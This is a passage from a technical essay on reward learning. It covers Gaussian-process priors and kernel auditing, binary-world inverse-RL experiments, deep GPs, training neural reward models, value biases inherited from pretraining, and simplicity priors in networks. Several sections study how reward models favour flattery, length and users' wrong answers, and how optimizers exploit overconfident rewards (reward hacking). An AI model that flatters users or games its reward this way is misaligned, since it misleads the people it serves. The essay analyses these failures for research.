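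|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.95 | −0.61 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.61 | −0.01 | 1.00 |

Both length-scales fit the observation perfectly, so the data can't determine which is right, but they give different predictions at x = 3. An optimizer choosing between x = 3 and a safe option worth 0.5 takes the safe option under the first kernel and x = 3 under the second.

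Now suppose the measured reward is −1. The predicted reward rises towards the prior mean of 0 with distance from the measured point, so untried points rank above the only one anyone has tried, and farther points rank higher. An optimizer that can reach x = 10 will choose it over x = 1, although there is no evidence that either is better. An optimizer that searches widely will find these distant points, where its choices depend on the designer's defaults instead of people's judgements.

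One response is to lower the prior mean. If it is −2, the posterior mean is −1 at x = 0, −1.39 at x = 1 and −1.99 at x = 3, so the known point, x = 0, ranks highest. But if the data are comparisons, lowering the prior mean doesn't change the ranking, because every posterior reward falls by the same amount. The designer needs a prior mean that is lower only for unfamiliar options, or a penalty on uncertainty.

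The penalty has to be large enough. After the reward of −1, subtracting one standard deviation gives x = 3 a score of −1.01, almost the same as the known point's, while subtracting two gives −2.01. The penalty is also wrong when the kernel is wrong. After the reward of 1, subtracting two standard deviations gives x = 1 a score of −0.98 with a length-scale of 1 but 0.30 with a length-scale of 3. If the length-scale is too long, the model overestimates the reward at nearby points and underestimates its uncertainty about them.

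### Auditing a fitted model

The designer can check four assumptions: the features, the smoothness, the prior mean and the kernel settings.

Missing features, like accuracy in the summary example, are the most harmful because no kernel can make up for them. Suppose a driver values a fast stretch of road at 1, or at −9 if a police car is near, and one fast stretch in ten has police nearby. A GP trained on measured rewards without a police feature would predict the average reward, 0, for every fast stretch and treat the variation as noise. Test data from the same road would not expose the mistake, since they contain the same mix. On a road with police near half of the fast stretches, the true average is −4, so the model's prediction of 0 would be obviously wrong.

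The natural way to check for a variable missing from the kernel's features is to test the learned reward in transfer environments, such as the new maps and roads on which Levine and colleagues scored every method. This test works only if the omitted variable behaves differently there. In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) add that outside toy problems, turning raw data such as images into features always loses information, so some omission is likely.

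To check the smoothness assumption, the designer can draw sample functions from the prior before fitting the model. If every sampled reward changes gradually with the distance to a police car, but the designer knows the true reward jumps at two car lengths, the kernel is wrong. A shorter length-scale allows the jump, but it also makes the reward wiggle where it should be flat.

The warped kernel of Levine and colleagues, which passes each feature through an S-shaped curve, is a repair for this case. For a feature value x, the curve is

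w(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − m)/c))

where m is the position of the threshold and c controls how sharp it is. With m at 2 car lengths and c at 0.1, distances of 1.5 and 2.5 become 0.01 and 0.99, while distances of 5 and 10 both become 1.00. If the feature's relevance weight is 16, the rewards at 1.5 and 2.5 are almost uncorrelated, and the rewards at 5 and 10 are almost identical. The ordinary kernel with the same weight would make 5 and 10 unrelated as well, so the model would have to learn the value of an empty road separately at each distance. The reward near the threshold can still take any shape, so the method does more than fit an S-shaped curve to the reward.

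Held-out likelihood, the probability that a fitted model gives to choices it has not seen, can test the prior mean. The designer has to hold out a whole region of the feature space, because randomly chosen test points are usually close to training points, and there the prior mean hardly affects predictions. Suppose the familiar options have rewards near −1 and the model gives distant options its prior mean of 0. If we ignore the posterior's spread, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will choose the distant option 73 percent of the time. If they choose it only 27 percent of the time, the model's average log probability is −1.04 per comparison, worse than the −0.69 of a coin toss.

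The kernel settings usually come from maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the data most probable within the kernel family the designer chose. In experiments on regression and classification, *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors* (2019) found that a squared-exponential GP performed suboptimally even when its length-scale was fitted this way. One of the paper's corrections widens the uncertainty bands by a factor of log n, which is almost seven for 1,000 observations. For Matérn kernels and noise-free data, *Asymptotic Bounds for Smoothness Parameter Estimates in Gaussian Process Interpolation* shows that maximum likelihood does not settle on a kernel rougher than the truth, but this does not rule out one that is too smooth and therefore overconfident. Guarantees against overconfidence in related settings exclude "deceptive" functions,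 whose smoothness no method can estimate from the data.

The practical way to test a kernel is to refit the model with another one. *Measuring the robustness of Gaussian processes to kernel choice* (Stephenson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a procedure. The analyst first names a decision, such as sounding an alarm if a patient's predicted heart rate exceeds 130 beats per minute. A program then makes larger and larger changes to the kernel until the decision flips. The analyst compares random functions drawn from the priors with the original and changed kernels, using the same random numbers so that any difference comes from the kernels. If both sets look equally plausible, the decision depended on an arbitrary choice of kernel.

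Plots of this kind don't work with many features. In those cases, Stephenson and colleagues measure the distance between the two priors and compare it with how far the original kernel moves when they refit its settings to resampled data. They found fragile decisions in heart-rate alarms, forecasts of carbon dioxide levels and the classification of handwritten digits. Some decisions were fragile even when an automatic method had selected the kernel. The procedure can show that a decision is fragile but can't certify that it is robust, because the search may miss a plausible kernel that would change it. For a reward model, the decision to test is the optimizer's choice of option. The choice between x = 3 and the safe option would fail the test immediately unless the designer had good reason to reject one of the two length-scales.

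### Binary world

Warping acts on one feature at a time, so it cannot help when no single feature matters by itself. Wulfmeier and colleagues built a benchmark with this property, called binary world. Each square of a grid is randomly blue or red, and its nine binary features are the colours of the square and its eight neighbours. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. The 32-by-32 grid and its noisy moves are the same as in objectworld, according to *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which later extended the benchmark to demonstrators with different goals.

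There are 512 possible patterns, of which 126 have four blue squares and 126 have five. A pattern with four blue squares has nine nearest neighbours, each differing from it in the colour of one square. Five of these have five blue squares and a negative reward, and the other four have three blue squares and a reward of zero. So none of a good pattern's nearest neighbours is good, although two good patterns can differ in as many as eight squares.

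A distance-based kernel gets this backwards. With a relevance weight of 1 on every feature, the squared exponential gives a prior correlation of 0.61 to patterns that differ in one square and 0.02 to patterns that differ in eight. Warping a binary feature only changes the gap between its two values, which the relevance weight already controls. The GP can still learn the reward by treating the patterns as unrelated, but then it needs evidence about all 512. Wulfmeier and colleagues saw this with GPIRL, which recovered the right reward for some of the patterns in its demonstrations but was inaccurate on patterns that weren't in them, and its reward map was too smooth overall. A neural network with two hidden layers did much better.

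A designer who knew the rule could solve the problem with one feature, the number of blue squares, which takes only ten values. The hard part is discovering that feature from the data. Giordano, Ray and Schmidt-Hieber (2022), in *On the inability of Gaussian process regression to optimally learn compositional functions*, proved that GPs have a general weakness here. They studied functions of the form

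f(x₁, …, x_d) = h(g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d))

Binary world has this form, with each g recording whether a square is blue and h turning the count into a reward. Giordano and colleagues showed that when d is at least 3, no GP with a prior mean of zero can learn all such functions at the best possible rate, whatever its kernel. For d = 9, the best possible error falls roughly as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes about 8 times as much data. The GP's worst-case error falls no faster than n^(−11/40), so halving it takes at least 12 times as much data. For GPs built from wavelets, a standard set of localized building blocks, it takes at least 2,048 times as much.

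The GP's uncertainty estimates also get worse. Either the posterior spread is much wider than necessary, or the credible sets (the regions that hold most of the posterior probability) miss the true function.

The theorem concerns continuous inputs and the hardest functions in the class. It doesn't rule out a kernel, such as one on the number of blue squares, that suits a particular function. It also doesn't apply to a GP that works on features learned from the data, as in a deep Gaussian process.

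### What the extra layers bought and cost

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) stacks two layers of GPs. The first layer turns the supplied features into new ones, and the second maps the new features to a reward. The demonstrations enter through the maximum-entropy model, as in GPIRL. Because a single objective trains both layers, the demonstrations shape the new features as well as the reward. Two patterns that are far apart in the original features can end up close together in the new ones, where an ordinary kernel works.

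On binary world with 128 demonstrations, the deep GP recovered the reward map more accurately than GPIRL and the linear methods did. When Jin and colleagues plotted the squares by their original features, good and bad squares were mixed together, but in the learned features they formed separate clusters. GPIRL and the deep GP both led to good policies on the training map, and GPIRL's weakness showed only on new maps, where the deep GP was significantly better. The deep GP also beat GPIRL on objectworld, on training and new maps. In the highway simulator, it came closest to the best policy and was least likely to speed near police.

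The extra layer makes exact inference impossible because the learned features are unknown and appear inside the inverse of a kernel matrix, and the reward is never measured directly. Earlier approximations for deep GPs assumed measured outputs, so they did not apply. Jin and colleagues instead maximize a lower bound on the log probability of the demonstrations. To make the bound computable, they replace the distributions over the learned features and inducing rewards with single points. The bound still penalizes moving the first layer away from its prior, which guards against overfitting.

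The theoretical advantage of depth also holds only under certain conditions. *Posterior contraction for deep Gaussian process priors* (2021) proves nearly optimal rates for functions composed of simpler ones, but only for priors that restrict the layers to carefully selected sets of functions, and the right selection depends on the optimal rate itself. *Deep Gaussian Process Priors for Bayesian Inference in Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2023) covers data that depend on the unknown function only indirectly, which is closer to reward learning. Its results suggest that adapting to an unknown structure slows convergence. The slowdown seems modest, since even on functions without that structure the deep prior converged almost as fast as a GP tailored to them. Jin and colleagues fix the number of layers in advance and do not use these specially constructed priors, so the support for their method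 comes from the experiments.

To predict rewards on a new map, the full deep GP method would average over the remaining uncertainty in the first layer. That takes too much computation, so the implementation uses point estimates throughout and returns one reward for each state, with no variance. Like GPIRL, it therefore gives an optimizer no warning when a state is unfamiliar.

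## Training a deep reward model and choosing its starting point

To train a neural reward model, engineers take a network that already predicts text well, adjust it until it also predicts which of two answers people pick, and test it on held-out comparisons. They don't specify features or a kernel, but this procedure still contains an implicit prior over rewards.

Neural reward models first appeared in work on demonstrations. Wulfmeier and colleagues tested theirs on small synthetic grids, and Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, used one on real robots. Their network calculated a cost (a negative reward) directly from the robot's state, without hand-made features, and a robot learned from human demonstrations to place a dish gently in a rack. The maximum-entropy model requires a sum over all possible paths, which nobody can compute for a robot arm, so they estimated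 it from the paths the robot tried while learning. They warned that a flexible cost lacks the structure that hand-made features impose, and added stronger penalties to compensate. Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained neural reward models on human comparisons, as the makers of chat assistants now do.

### From comparisons to scores

Training starts from a pretrained language model, a network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Usually its makers have also trained it to follow instructions. For a prompt x and a response y, the network's last layer produces a long list of numbers, z(x, y). The engineer replaces the part that predicts tokens with a scalar head, a list of weights w of the same length, and the reward is

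r(x, y) = w · z(x, y)

For each comparison, the training program then calculates the loss

log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

which is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice that the person made. The loss is 0.69 if the two responses have equal rewards, 0.31 if the chosen one leads by one, and 0.05 if it leads by three. If it trails by three, the loss is 3.05. Gradient descent adjusts the head and usually the network underneath it to reduce the average loss.

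Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) made typical training choices in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*. They trained each model for one epoch (one pass through the data) and tried ten learning rates. They saved a copy every 20 steps and kept the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set. Engineers usually stop after one epoch to avoid overfitting, but two epochs can also work well. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models for *RewardBench 2*. They list 18 models, each the best for its combination of starting model and data, and eight of these had trained for two epochs.

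Accuracy here means the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, regardless of the margin. A model that always scores the better response 0.01 higher is as accurate as one that scores it 10 higher, although under the Bradley–Terry model, these margins correspond to preference probabilities of 50.2 and 99.995 percent. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make later training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal rewards to the responses that the language model is likely to write. They also point out that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the benchmark's responses differ from those the optimizer will produce.

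### What the loss leaves open

Minimizing the loss, which has no prior term, gives a single reward function with no estimate of its uncertainty. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) describe the standard reward model as a Bayesian one whose distribution over a response's features has collapsed to a single point. They list overconfident scores among the consequences.

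With flexible models, the most probable reward function may not exist. If readers compared summaries A and B ten times and picked B nine times, the loss would be lowest when B's reward exceeded A's by log 9, or about 2.2. But preference datasets for text usually record only one winner for each pair, so a single vote pushes the model towards certainty. Once a network ranks every pair as labelled, doubling all its rewards lowers the loss on every pair, however large the rewards already are, so no finite reward function is best.

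In practice the leads grow slowly, because the loss becomes flatter as they grow. Consider a model whose only adjustable number is the lead m in one comparison. Under gradient descent with small steps, m grows at the rate 1/(1 + exp(m)), so if it starts at zero it satisfies

m + exp(m) = t + 1

where t is the training time. The lead is 4.6 at t = 100 and 9.2 at t = 10,000. Stopping at the earlier time gives a predicted probability of 99 percent, and stopping at the later one gives 99.99 percent. The data are the same in both cases, so the difference in confidence comes entirely from the stopping time. Early stopping therefore acts much like a prior against large differences in reward.

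Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, has a more exact Bayesian interpretation. Adding a penalty of (λ/2)w² to the total loss is equivalent to giving the weight w a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/λ, and minimizing that loss gives the most probable weight under the posterior. Suppose two responses differ by one unit in a single feature, and one person prefers the response with more of it. With a prior variance of 1, the most probable weight is 0.40, and the model gives a 60 percent probability that the next person will agree. With a variance of 100, the weight is 3.36 and the probability is 97 percent. The equivalence is only approximate for AdamW, the optimizer that Ahrabian and colleagues used, because it shrinks the weights in a separate step.

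Engineers usually choose these settings by validation accuracy rather than from beliefs about human preferences. Accuracy cannot reveal that rewards are on the wrong scale, because multiplying every reward by ten leaves all the rankings unchanged. Held-out likelihood would reveal it, because it penalizes a confident mistake far more than a hesitant one.

### The starting model as a kernel

Weight decay and early stopping limit how far training moves the reward function. The starting model determines which changes are easy, and an important special case shows how. Suppose the engineer leaves the network fixed, starts the head's weights at zero and trains only the head. Each comparison then pushes w along the difference between the chosen and the rejected response's features. After training, the reward of any new response y is

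r(y) = Σᵢ cᵢ [k(y, chosenᵢ) − k(y, rejectedᵢ)], with k(a, b) = z(a) · z(b)

where the sum runs over the comparisons and the coefficients cᵢ come from training. This is the form that a GP's estimate takes. With weight decay, training finds exactly the most probable reward function under a GP prior whose kernel is proportional to k. The kernel has not disappeared. The company that pretrained the network chose it, without having reward functions in mind.

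Suppose the data contain one comparison, in which people preferred a warm answer to a cold one, and c is 1. In one network, the word "love" has a kernel value 0.8 higher with the warm answer than with the cold one, and for "freedom" the difference is 0.3. In another network, the two differences are swapped. Both reward models rank the warm answer first, but the first model gives "love" a higher reward than "freedom" and the second does the opposite, although neither word appears in the data.

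Training the full network also changes the features, so the kernel changes during training. But comparisons still affect the model only through the responses they contain. If only the head is trained and the two responses in each pair never differ along some direction in feature space, the loss never changes the head's weight in that direction.

### Values that survive training

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured how much of the starting model remains in finished reward models. They studied ten leading public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, six built on Meta's Llama 3 family of language models and four on Google's Gemma 2.

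The method uses questions with one-word answers, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model can score every word in its vocabulary as an answer, which gives a complete ranking without sampling. In earlier work with this method, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

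For the new study, the researchers used a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. The researchers asked 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

On the question about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the question about the worst thing, so the difference can't be explained by each family scoring certain words highly whatever the question. The effect sizes (Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation) were between 0.40 and 0.43. If the ranks were normally distributed, a random rank from the family that scores a group of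 words higher would be higher than one from the other family about 61 percent of the time.

The difference is one of degree, since communion words outnumbered agency words in both families. On average, the ten top-scoring words of a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those of a Llama-based model included 3.67 and 2.33. A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. When models scored words as the best thing, Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher, and Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher. When they scored words as the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for loyalty, sanctity and authority kept the same direction, which suggests that they partly reflect how each family scores the words themselves.

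To look for the source, Christian and colleagues took a small Llama and a small Gemma language model, before any reward training, and calculated the probability that each gives to every agency and communion word as an answer. The same split appeared in both the instruction-trained and the purely pretrained versions.

They also compared the language models by treating one as if it were the other after reward training. Standard theory says that training a language model on a reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original, multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential function of its reward. The logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities therefore behaves like a reward that would turn one into the other. Raw ratios give too much importance to answers that neither model would produce, so the researchers weighted them:

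score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p)

Here p and q are the probabilities under Gemma and Llama. A nonsense token with probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁹ has a log ratio of 6.9 but a score of almost zero. "Freedom" had the highest score of all tokens, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

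### How much data it takes

Public reward models differ in many ways, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same loss, settings and data for both. When they trained on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed until about a third of the way through training, and then stayed roughly constant.

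In tests on a second dataset with 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons, more data shrank the gap, but it took about 100,000 comparisons to mitigate it. A third starting model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, favoured communion words even more than Gemma did, and its gap with the others had not closed at 106,000 comparisons.

The gap can persist even after training on a large dataset. Two public reward models, one Llama-based and one Gemma-based, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had used a method that keeps the original language head and penalizes the network for losing its ability to generate text. In Bayesian terms, this strengthens the prior around the starting model, so one would expect a larger inherited gap, although Christian and colleagues did not isolate the method's effect.

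The figure of 100,000 comparisons is specific to this setting. All these runs used low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, so training the whole network might remove the gap faster. The measure also covers only one contrast between values, agency versus communion. Probably only a small share of the comparisons bear on those values, and a value that comes up less often could need far more comparisons.

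One-word answers are also unlike the long responses in most preference datasets, so the test is a poor guide to how often the bias would change the ranking of two ordinary answers. It is still useful for seeing the prior, because a response's score depends more on the starting model when the response is less like the training data. Earlier work found the same qualitative patterns in answers of up to nine tokens.

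### Skills carry over too

Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from 40 language models on the same data. On RewardBench, a standard test of about 3,000 comparisons, the best starting models led to scores 3 to 14 percent higher than the usual choice, a Llama 3 model of similar size. The best ones came from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. Malik and colleagues, who used other data and a harder benchmark, found that reward models based on Llama 3.1 performed strongly overall. But on mathematics, reward models based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat even those based on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The Qwen model is itself good at mathematics, and no choice of preference data made up for the difference.

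The starting model's stage of training also affects the reward model's score. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models on identical comparisons and got a score of 72.9 when they started from a Llama 3.1 8B that had only been pretrained, and 84.2 when they started from a version also trained on examples of following instructions. They found that further preference training of the starting model lowered the score by 3 to 5 percent, but Malik and colleagues saw no such drop with the same family of models.

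A high benchmark score does not make a starting model suitable for every use. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the language model Tulu 3 by reinforcement learning. Reward models built on Tulu 3 itself generally worked well, even with mediocre benchmark scores. Some top-scoring reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct often gave little improvement, although Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct derive from the same pretrained Llama.

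### What the comparisons teach by accident

More data can weaken a bias that comes from the starting model, but it strengthens one that comes from the labels, because the reward model is learning what people actually chose. The best-known label bias is towards longer responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones, and that reinforcement learning turns a slight preference for length into a large one. Some of that preference is real, since two methods that removed it lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer response.

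In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) isolated such features by having a language model rewrite answers to be longer, vaguer, more flattering, heavier in jargon or formatted as lists, while changing as little else as possible. The models they tested favoured the list version 89.5 percent of the time and the longer version 60.1 percent. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two responses had list formatting, annotators picked it 65.5 percent of the time.

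Even a reward model that did not exaggerate the annotators' habit would show part of the increase from 65.5 to 89.5 percent. A Bradley–Terry model that had learned the habit perfectly would add 0.64 to the reward of a list, so a list would always score higher than an otherwise equal answer. The reward models' scores for lists agreed with the majority of human judges on about 85 percent of the rewritten pairs.

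Vagueness and jargon are clearer failures, since the reward models disagreed with the majority of judges on more than half of those pairs. Across the five features, a feature's presence had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's choice and −0.12 with human choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the models on extra pairs in which the response with the unwanted feature lost. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose by about four points for lists and flattery, where the models had not been exaggerating.

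Corrections for bias can also overshoot. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, plus a padded version of each correct solution that was almost three times as long. An older model picked the correct solution more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, picked it less often when it was padded, and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long right one. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer also lowered accuracy in all five models, by an average of 22.6 percent.

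Fein and colleagues reduced the errors for length and hedging by finding and removing the direction in the network's features that separates, for example, hedged from direct answers. This did not work for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. When they added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each reward model could answer correctly, the models favoured the wrong answer 24 to 63 percent of the time. Removing the direction for agreement also reduced agreement with users who were right.

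Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how this preference gets from the labels into the reward. For a prompt that contains a false belief, let P be the probability that annotators prefer a given agreeing response to a given correction. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, agreeing responses get a higher mean reward than corrections exactly when the average of log(P/(1 − P)) over all such pairs is positive.

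Annotators can prefer an agreeing answer to most corrections even when the corrections have the higher mean reward. Suppose they prefer the agreeing answer to each of nine mediocre corrections 55 percent of the time, but to a tenth, excellent correction only 1 percent of the time. The average log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer is then −0.28, so its reward is below the corrections' mean. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses that they generated for each prompt. The agreeing responses had the higher mean reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts.

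The proof assumes unlimited data and an unrestricted reward function, so a universal prior would not remove this bias, which comes from the observation model. Replacing the annotators with an AI system doesn't necessarily remove it either. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) defines the reward as a weighted sum of scores on a written rubric, and fits the weights to judgements by a Gemma model guided by Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. One remedy in the paper is to fix the signs of the weights in advance, which amounts to writing down part of the prior.

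### Swapping the starting model

An engineer can measure how much the starting model contributes by changing only that model, just as one might refit a Gaussian process with another kernel. The engineer trains reward models from two or more language models on the same comparisons, in the same order and with the same settings, then scores the same set of responses with each. The engineer then needs to convert the scores to ranks within each prompt, because their zero point is arbitrary and their scale depends partly on when training stopped. Training each starting model twice with different random seeds also helps, since only differences larger than those between the two runs count as an effect of the starting model.

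The responses should include held-out pairs, answers from the language model that the engineer plans to optimize, and probes of values such as the one-word questions. Two models that are each 90 percent accurate on the held-out pairs can still rank up to a fifth of them differently, so similar accuracy is weak evidence that the models agree. Where the rankings differ, the comparisons left the order open and the starting model determined it. Repeating the test with half the data shows whether the disagreement shrinks as comparisons are added. If it doesn't, more comparisons of the same kind probably won't remove it, and the engineer needs pairs that address the disagreement directly.

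The Skywork-Reward-V2 models already come close to providing a comparison of starting points, since their developers used one training procedure on several language models. Malik et al. and Fein et al. tested two versions of about the same size.

| Measure | Based on Llama 3.1 8B | Based on Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, overall score | 84.1 | 78.4 |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | 77.6 | 77.0 |
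| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 66.3 | 50.0 |
| Favours a user's wrong answer | 31% | 24% |
| Favours a user's right answer | 89% | 96% |
| Correlation of favoured confidence label with correctness | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The Qwen-based and Llama-based models perform almost equally on mathematics but differ widely on precise instructions, such as a request to avoid a certain letter. The Qwen-based model handles users' suggestions better in both directions, while the Llama-based model is better at matching statements of confidence to correct answers. The figures for users' suggestions are slightly less comparable than the others, because Fein and colleagues used only the questions that each model could answer without help.

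Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they can share errors that come from the labels or from similar pretraining text. Both versions favour a user's wrong answer at least 24 percent of the time, and a swap alone would not reveal a shared error. Ensembles that measure uncertainty by the disagreement between differently pretrained models have the same limit. To find shared errors, the engineer needs an outside standard, such as rewritten pairs with fresh human judgements. An easier first check is to correlate each model's scores with surface features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses simple counts for this, including the number of characters, paragraph breaks, bold markers and exclamation marks.

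## Whether a network's preference for simple functions replaces a universal prior

A network's implicit prior might work well for reward learning even though nobody designed it for that purpose. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, and the universal prior also gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. If the two preferences agreed closely enough, a deep reward model would pass the weight test without anyone writing down a prior.

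### Random weights give simple functions

A network's weights determine the function it computes, and many settings of the weights give the same function. Drawing the weights at random therefore defines a prior over functions, where P(f) is the probability that the draw produces the function f.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured this prior for functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. A reward model of this kind would judge a response good or bad from seven yes-or-no facts about it. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such functions. The network had ten layers of 40 units, and they drew its weights from a normal distribution 100 million times.

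They measured a function's complexity, K, by how well a Lempel–Ziv method, the kind used in zip files, compresses its string. These methods save space by exploiting repetition, so a function that always returns "no", whose string is 128 zeros, has a very low K, while a string of coin tosses has a high K.

When the weights had a standard deviation of 1, the probability that a random network produced a given function fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the function's complexity. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. For example, there are about 2⁸⁰ times as many functions of complexity 100 as of complexity 20, but each is about 2⁸⁰ times less likely. The random networks therefore produced simple and complex functions about equally often.

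A small change in the exponent upsets this balance. If the probability fell as 2^(−0.9K) instead, the functions of complexity 100 would together be 256 times as likely as those of complexity 20. Mingard and colleagues produced a weaker preference of this kind by raising the standard deviation of the weights to 8. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but the complex ones were so numerous that together they still had most of the probability.

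The researchers then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the other half. The network with the stronger preference for simplicity made far fewer errors than the other on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones.

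A network's preference for simple functions seems to come mostly from how its weights map to functions, not from the training method. Mingard and colleagues multiplied the prior over complexity by the chance that a function of that complexity fits the training data. The result closely predicted the complexity of the functions the networks learned, across 1,000 random starting points. They found a similar pattern in tests on small sets of images, though they could not calculate the likelihoods for those tests.

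### Small weights and short programs

Lempel–Ziv compression detects repetition, which is only one way for a function to be simple. A short program can print the first million binary digits of π, but zipping them saves almost no space. The universal prior would therefore give the digits much more weight than a prior based on Lempel–Ziv complexity would.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a link to program length itself. Among all the weight settings θ with which a network computes the function f, the smallest satisfies

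min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

Here K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, not the Lempel–Ziv measure. ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to the power p. Weight decay penalizes this sum with p = 2. The precision δ is the gap between neighbouring allowed values of a weight. The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

The proof translates networks into programs and back. Every nonzero weight adds at least δᵖ to the norm, so a small norm means few nonzero weights. A program can describe a network with n nonzero weights by listing their positions, which takes about log₂ n bits each. In the other direction, the positions of about K/log₂ K nonzero weights can store a program of K bits, and the rest of the network can decode and run it.

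The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The network is a looped transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly and adds one position to its memory at each step, so it can run any program for as long as necessary.
- Every weight is a multiple of δ within a fixed range, and neither δ nor the range changes as the functions become more complex.
- Intermediate calculations use exact fractions.
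- The function gives an output for every input.

The upper and lower bounds have the same leading constant, but the convergence is slow. For a million-bit program, the formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights, while the network in Musat's proof needs about 375,000 just to store the program.

Musat also shows that training with the right amount of weight decay would, in the limit, compress the data as well as the most probable hypothesis under the universal prior. The right amount depends on the length of the best possible compression, which nobody can compute, but a rough estimate would do because only the logarithm of the length matters. A more serious limitation is that the result applies only to the global optimum, and the theorem does not show that training finds it.

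A standard reward model does not meet the first assumption either. It reads a response in one pass through a fixed number of layers, so it can't run a program that needs more steps than those layers allow. A judge model that writes out its reasoning before scoring comes closer, because the intermediate text can serve as memory.

The theorem also doesn't extend the results of the random-weight experiments to all short programs. Musat's results for very wide looped networks with independent random weights were mostly negative. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, networks with a small norm become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost no networks ever produce any output. The smallest network for a function can therefore track program length even though typical random networks do not.

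### A very wide network is a Gaussian process

A random network with one hidden layer approaches a GP, like those in the earlier sections, as its number of units grows. The network's output is a sum of contributions from its units, so if the weights are independent and random, the central limit theorem makes the outputs at any finite set of inputs jointly normal in the limit. The network's architecture determines the GP's kernel.

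Suppose each unit returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise (a ReLU unit), and the inputs all have the same length as vectors. The prior correlation between the outputs for two inputs then depends only on the angle θ between them:

correlation = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π

It is 1 for identical inputs, 0.32 for inputs at right angles and 0 for opposite ones. For deeper networks, a similar calculation goes through the layers one at a time.

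The preference for simple functions remains in this limit. Mingard and colleagues repeated their seven-input test with a squared-error loss, which let them calculate the GP's posterior exactly. The posterior closely matched the results of their much smaller trained networks. A GP with a suitable kernel therefore has much the same preference for simple functions, so that preference alone is not a reason to choose a deep reward model over a GP.

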